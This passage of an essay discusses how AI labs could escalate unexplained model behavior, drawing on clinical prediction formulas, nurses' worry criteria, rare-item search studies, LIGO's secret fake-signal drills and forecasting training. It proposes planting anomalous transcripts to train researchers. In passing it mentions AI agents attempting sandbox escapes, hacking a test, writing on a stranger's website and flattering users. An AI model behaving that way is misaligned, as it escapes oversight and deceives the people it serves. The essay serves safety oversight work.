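Formulas do well largely because they give the same weight to the same evidence every time, while an expert may judge the same case differently on different days. The DENWIS results fit this pattern, since the checklist of signs did slightly better than the nurses' overall worry.

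Meehl also described when people should ignore a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90 percent chance that a certain professor will go to the movies tonight, but someone then learns that he has just broken his leg. The formula does not account for broken legs, because they are too rare to have affected the data behind it, but anyone sensible would predict that he will stay at home.

Experts tend to overuse this exception. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reported that experts who could overrule a formula usually did worse than the formula alone, because they found too many exceptions. The professor's injury is a good reason to overrule the formula because it is a plain fact with an obvious effect on whether he goes out. An agent writing on a stranger's website is a similar fact for an AI lab. A tester's feeling that GPT-4o was slightly off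 is less clear evidence, although it was right.

*Nurses' Experiences and Perceptions of two Early Warning Score systems* reports that nurses in focus groups at six Danish hospitals found early warning scores helpful for identifying patients who were getting worse, but were frustrated by the scores' inflexibility. The worry criterion is one way to address this complaint. It lets a nurse call the team when the score is normal, but a nurse who isn't worried still can't cancel a call that the vital signs require.

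An AI lab could likewise let researchers escalate results that its written rules miss, but not dismiss results that the rules flag. In the earlier example, eight of the 400 odd results a year are serious, a false alarm takes 2 person-days, and a miss wastes 500. If a written list of triggers catches five of the serious problems and also flags 40 harmless oddities, the lab loses 1,580 person-days a year to errors. If researchers may also report anything else that worries them, and this adds two serious problems and 60 harmless ones, the loss falls to 700. If they may also dismiss results that the list flags, they might correctly drop 30 harmless ones but wrongly drop one serious problem, and the loss would rise to 1,140.

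These figures are invented, and the conclusion depends on the first check of each alarm being quick. If each false alarm took 20 person-days, using the list alone would lose 2,300 person-days, and letting researchers add their worries would lose 2,500. A lab that wants researchers to report hunches therefore has to make them quick to check.

### What a lab can write down

The evidence for formulas applies only partly to early results. Meehl's formulas came from many past cases with known outcomes, and no lab has published such a record for its odd transcripts. Labs can manage without precise weights, since Dawes showed in 1979 that formulas that just count the favorable signs often predict nearly as well as carefully fitted ones. He also found that people are much better at choosing and recognizing the signs than at combining them. A lab could therefore let researchers report what they see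 and use a simple rule to decide how urgent it is.

The easiest rules to write cover what happens after someone becomes concerned: whom to tell, how soon that person must respond, and who can pause a run. These questions do not depend on what the model did, so managers can settle them in advance and test the answers in a drill. The warnings at Babcock & Wilcox before Three Mile Island stalled over these same questions.

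Such a rule could be short enough to print on a badge, like the criteria in the MERIT hospitals. Anyone who could not explain a model's behavior by the end of the day would call the safety lead on duty, and worry would be a sufficient reason to call. If the lead did not answer within an hour, the call would go to a named deputy. The lead or deputy could pause a run for a day without permission, and only a named senior person who had read the report could restart it early.

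What counts as odd is much harder to write down, because it depends on what researchers expected, and their expectations change with each model. The examples OpenAI gives for its triggers closely match what its agents did in the summer of 2026. These triggers would catch another attempt to escape a sandbox, but they would not have caught the first mentions of goblins or the low self-rating that led researchers to emergent misalignment. A list of triggers may discourage reports of new behavior if researchers assume that anything not on it is unimportant.

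Hospitals have written staff unease into their rules by leaving one criterion vague. Byrne, Massey and colleagues (2025) note in *When Nurses Worry* that early warning systems often include nurse worry, although its meaning is not always clear. A vague criterion can work because the team that responds will examine the patient anyway. A lab can likewise accept "this worries me" as a reason to escalate, as long as the person who responds looks at the transcript.

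The lab can then use those calls to improve its list. Douw and colleagues started with nurses' own words, merged the ones that meant the same thing and tested which signs predicted decline. A lab could do the same with a year of reports, adding signs that turned out to indicate real problems and removing those that new models have made routine. Because a common behavior can still be harmful, the lab should remove a sign only after someone has confirmed that the behavior is harmless.

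Writing a rule is easier than getting people to follow it, as the MERIT hospitals found. For every serious problem it eventually discovers, a lab should work out when someone first had reason to escalate it, and count how often anyone did. If people escalated only 30 percent of these problems, a longer list of triggers is unlikely to help much, and the lab should find out why they did not escalate the rest.

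## Whether the judgment can be trained

A written rule can tell people whom to call, but someone still has to recognize that a patient or a transcript looks wrong. The experience of nurses who care for sick newborns suggests that at least part of this skill can be taught. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that some of these nurses could detect a life-threatening infection before blood tests did, although at first they could not explain how. Interviewers asked them about specific cases and identified a range of signs, including some that were not yet in the medical literature and a few that were the opposite of the signs in adults. Researchers confirmed the findings with nurses at a second hospital and turned them into a course for new nurses, which spread widely. The paper gives no figures for how much the course improved detection.

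### When intuition deserves trust

Gary Klein, who had studied fire officers who recognized danger without comparing options, and Daniel Kahneman, who had long studied how often intuition goes wrong, mostly agreed about when to trust a professional's intuition, though they had expected not to. In their view, people develop skilled intuition only where certain signs reliably go with certain outcomes, and only after long practice with quick and clear feedback. Firefighting and nursing often meet both conditions, but picking stocks does not, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

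A person's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold. In the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt just as sure about each new candidate.

Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed that a hospital patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls settings where feedback misleads "wicked" environments.

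AI research only partly meets the first condition. Some signs, such as an attempt to get around a block, have stayed useful from one model to the next, but others go out of date within months. A lab can do little about this except give researchers time with each new model before they rely on their intuition about it.

The second condition is easier to improve, because most flags now seem to get no verdict. But a wrong verdict may be worse than none. When OpenAI's on-call staff advised in June 2026 that the hacking test could continue, anyone involved could have come to believe that such behavior was harmless.

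Researchers may also be good at one kind of judgment and poor at another. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the norm. Auditors, for example, can be skilled with accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud. A researcher who suspects that a grader is broken usually learns within a day whether they were right, but one who suspects that a model is deceptive may never find out. Training will therefore probably work better for some parts of the decision than for others.

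### Finding rare problems

People are more likely to miss things that are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers do an artificial baggage-screening task. The volunteers missed about 7 percent of the targets when half the images contained one, and about 30 percent when only one in 100 did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that trained radiologists and airport security officers are prone to the same effect.

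The effect is larger for the rarest items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. A serious problem may well be even rarer in a lab's transcripts.

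Wolfe and other colleagues later tried seven remedies, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one increased detection. That remedy gave volunteers short bursts of searching in which targets were common and they learned whether they had been right. It also increased false alarms.

Many countries use a similar method at airports. Software inserts a picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag, and tells screeners who spot it that it was a test. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the principle on 102 students, who looked for a letter T among 12 shapes. In one block, each student did 250 ordinary trials without feedback, and 10 percent of them contained a T. Another block added 50 trials with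 feedback to the same number of ordinary ones. For about half the students, the extra trials came at random points and all contained a T, which raised the share of trials with a T from 10 to 25 percent.

The students found more of the targets in the ordinary trials when the block also included extra trials, and false alarms stayed below 2.2 percent. In a second experiment, they searched for both T's and O's, and the researchers varied how often each letter appeared in the extra trials. The benefit for each letter depended on how often that letter had appeared, and practice at finding one did little to help students find the other.

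Another of the experiments suggested that the extra targets helped by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone did not explain the improvement. If so, planted examples mostly direct people's attention, and the effect may fade when the planting stops. Planted examples may also add little where two people already read each transcript. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that screening with inserted test images was no more sensitive than having two people screen each case.

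A transcript is very different from a screen of letters, and nobody appears to have measured how the rarity of problems affects people who read transcripts. The most useful lesson for a lab is to vary the problems it plants. If every planted transcript shows a sandbox escape, researchers will probably get better at finding sandbox escapes but may still overlook a model that flatters its users.

### LIGO's secret drill

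Physicists have used fake signals to rehearse everything that happens after someone notices a real one. LIGO, a pair of detectors in Louisiana and Washington State, looks for gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space from violent events such as black hole collisions. Nobody had detected one directly when LIGO and its European partner, Virgo, began their joint run in 2009. The scientists agreed to let a few trusted colleagues secretly add fake signals to the data. These colleagues would record what they had added, even if it was nothing, in an envelope that would stay sealed until the analysis was complete.

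On September 16, 2010, the detectors picked up a strong signal that seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major, and the scientists named it the Big Dog. They knew it might be fake but had agreed to treat it as real. Within hours, a space telescope and several on the ground were pointed at that part of the sky. Over the following months, teams checked whether noise or an instrument fault could have produced the signal, and estimated that noise would produce one like it about once in 7,000 years.

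To write the paper, they had to settle how much evidence a discovery required. Some wanted to claim only "evidence" and others a "detection", and an insider told Nautilus that they argued over every word. A separate committee reviewed the work, and the collaboration voted unanimously that it was good enough to announce. On March 14, 2011, the director opened the envelope and revealed that the Big Dog was a fake.

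The drill also exposed mistakes in its own setup. According to LIGO, the scientists had identified two black holes, but their colleagues had meant to simulate a black hole and a neutron star in a different part of the sky. The colleagues had used old software with two bugs. Once the analysts corrected for these, they recovered the right answers.

The exercise took six months, and an earlier one had taken 18. Harry Collins, a sociologist who watched both, said in Scientific American's *Has Giant LIGO Experiment Seen Gravitational Waves?* (2015) that the work could be valuable but took so much time that it damaged people's home lives. The possibility of a fake also gave tired scientists a reason to relax. Weinstein (2017), in *Searching for Gravitational Waves with LIGO*, summed up the choice as "Nobel prize, or a good night's sleep?" but still thought the fakes were worthwhile because they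 gave everyone a reason to doubt what they already believed.

### When the real signal looked like a drill

On September 14, 2015, four days before LIGO's upgraded detectors were due to begin their first official run, Marco Drago noticed a signal in Hannover, Germany. It looked almost too perfect, and many of his colleagues assumed it was a test. In LIGO's *New Territory*, one scientist recalls immediately assuming that someone had added a signal and forgotten to label it. When the colleague he suspected denied it, he decided that the team that ran secret tests must have run one without warning.

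The team swore it had done nothing. Drago wondered whether the denial was part of the test, according to a *New Yorker* article in The Open Notebook's *Storygram* (2018). Others worried about sabotage. They identified four people who knew enough to fake the signal and hide the evidence, questioned them, and found no motive.

The scientists could settle the question because LIGO's equipment recorded every fake signal. During the earlier drills, analysts had promised not to look at that record. This time, as Weinstein describes, they asked to see it, got permission at once and found no fake. The other checks took months, and LIGO announced the discovery on February 11, 2016.

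By 2015 the collaboration had already agreed on what a discovery required and had practiced the checks, but nobody can say how it would have handled the signal without the drill. Suspecting that the signal was another drill did little harm, because it had already passed and the data were safe. At an AI lab the model might still be running, so a researcher who waits to hear that it was only a test could let real damage continue.

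In *LIGO-Virgo "firedrills"*, Katsavounidis (2021) worries that the possibility of a fake can make analysts less attentive and less willing to search. To limit this, he suggests confining drills to a short period fixed in advance, and he thinks finishing quickly with satisfactory findings may be better than finishing slowly with perfect ones.

### Putting a number on a hunch

Researchers also have to estimate how likely an odd result is to be serious. Their estimates are well calibrated if, for example, about 3 percent of the results they rate at 3 percent turn out to be serious. The best evidence that people can improve at this comes from the Good Judgment Project, in which thousands of volunteers forecast world events in a tournament funded by US intelligence agencies. The project's researchers randomly assigned some of them to a short course on probability, which covered habits such as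 starting from the base rate and averaging several estimates.

The course took less than an hour. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016) that over four years it improved accuracy by 6 to 11 percent compared with no training. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the average of

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. An improvement of 6 to 11 percent would take a score of 0.20 to between 0.18 and 0.19, which is a lot for an hour's work but would not turn a poor forecaster into a good one.

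The forecasters answered questions that had a clear answer by a set date, which many early results lack. The Brier score is also a poor test when serious problems are rare. Suppose 2 percent of odd results are serious. A researcher who gives every result a 0 percent chance of being serious scores 0.0200, and one who gives every result a 2 percent chance scores 0.0196. The scores are nearly identical, but if both researchers report anything with at least a 0.4 percent chance, the first would report nothing and the second would report everything.

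Checking whether small probabilities are accurate also takes a long time. If a perfectly calibrated researcher gives each of 100 results a 3 percent chance of being serious, anywhere from none to six could easily turn out to be serious. A lab should therefore also check whether researchers gave higher probabilities to the serious results than to the harmless ones.

### Teaching people to speak up

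Hospitals have tried to teach staff to speak up about danger, with less success. *A Systematic Review Exploring the Content and Outcomes of Interventions to Improve Psychological Safety, Speaking Up and Voice Behaviour* (Róisín O'Donovan and Eilish McAuliffe, 2020) covers 14 programs meant to encourage speaking up or make teams feel safer. Most taught staff through methods such as workshops, videos and simulations. Some produced improvements and others did not. Few studies measured behavior objectively, so it is hard to tell whether staff spoke up more or only said that they would. The reviewers doubted that education alone could change deep-rooted habits.

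A randomized experiment supports their doubts. Daniel Raemer and colleagues (2016), in *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*, gave some experienced anesthesiologists a workshop on speaking up before a simulated operation. The simulation gave all the participants reasons to challenge a surgeon, a nurse and another anesthesiologist. Those who had attended the workshop did not speak up measurably better than the rest.

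This fits the evidence on why people stay silent. Employees who fear a manager's reaction already know how to raise a concern, so teaching them how to word it does not remove the fear. A lab would probably do better to train the managers who receive reports, and to measure how many planted problems people escalate rather than ask whether they feel comfortable doing so.

### Why choosing experiments is a different skill

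AI models are becoming good at part of a researcher's judgment. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well people and models choose experiments. They wrote eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist harmful prompts. The person or model being tested only proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip.

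Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, had at least two attempt each task, and used the best human attempt for comparison. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half as much computing to reach the same score. An average attempt cost $282 for the model and $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

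TasteVal tests only experiment design, which is a different skill from recognizing danger. Each task came with a problem someone had already chosen and a score that showed within minutes whether an idea had worked, while a researcher with an odd transcript has neither. *TastyBench*, another attempt to measure research taste, treats noticing that an anomaly deserves investigation as a separate skill from designing experiments.

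When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half. With so few tasks, the drop could have been due to chance. The models were also worse than the experts at deciding whether a result meant anything. In the transcripts the researchers reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much the score varied from run to run, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

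That habit is easy to teach, and it applies to early results because a researcher who does not know how much a model's behavior normally varies cannot tell whether a new result is odd. Judging danger is harder to teach because experts do not fully agree about what matters. Anthropic had experienced safety researchers compare research proposals and kept the cases where people tended to agree. Even for these, it estimated that other researchers would match the chosen answers only 77 percent of the time.

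### A proposed training program

No AI lab appears to have published a test of whether training improves this kind of judgment, so any program is still a proposal. In a reasonable one, researchers would log predictions, review results that include planted anomalies, and get feedback on every result they flag.

Before each experiment, researchers would spend a few minutes writing down what they expected and how sure they were. Ordinary experiments finish within days, so researchers would quickly learn how often they were wrong about a new model. To think of less obvious failures, a team could use Klein's premortem, in which team members imagine that the run has already been a disaster and each take two minutes to write down why.

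Organizers would also plant invented or altered transcripts among the real ones. Most would draw on different past incidents, and a few would show something new. As soon as someone reported one, the organizers would say it was planted and point out the signs. They would keep a sealed list of all the planted transcripts, as LIGO did with its fake signals, so that none could end up in an incident record or a model's training data.

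Everyone who flagged a real result would be told whether it was judged serious, harmless or still unexplained, and on what evidence. The "unexplained" verdict matters because a reviewer under pressure to close a case might otherwise call it harmless. Someone would later reopen a sample of the harmless verdicts and investigate some results that nobody had flagged, since researchers can't learn what they missed from feedback on flags alone.

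The table's figures are rough and invented, and are based on a lab with 20 researchers, eight-hour days, and the 255 reports a year from the earlier example.

| Part of the program | Assumed work | Person-days a year |
|---|---|---|
| Logged predictions | 5 minutes per researcher on 200 days | 42 |
| Planted anomalies | 50 transcripts, 2 days each to make | 100 |
| Feedback on flags | 1 hour for each of 255 reports | 32 |

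The total is 174 person-days, not counting the later rechecks. If missing a serious problem does as much harm as losing 500 person-days, catching just one more such problem every two years would make the program worthwhile. But the program could also do harm, for instance by making researchers resent being tested or distracting them from real transcripts.

The strongest objection is that drills teach people to spot drills. Becker's students improved mainly on targets like the planted ones, and LIGO's scientists suspected that a real signal was fake. Fixing the dates of drills in advance, as Katsavounidis suggests, would reduce that suspicion, but planted transcripts may keep people alert only while they expect them. A lab could therefore plant transcripts all year, since organizers can tell within minutes whether a reported transcript was planted. It could hold full drills, in which people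 practice pausing a run, only in an announced week. Researchers would treat everything as real until the organizers told them otherwise, and the organizers would never falsely deny having planted something.

A lab can also test the objection. It could start the program with a random half of its teams, then show both halves planted problems of a kind neither had seen. If the trained teams did better only on familiar problems, they would have learned to recognize the drills. To have a good chance of detecting an improvement from 40 to 60 percent, the lab would need about 200 readings, 100 from each half. It could get these by having ten researchers read each of 20 new transcripts, provided they did not compare notes.
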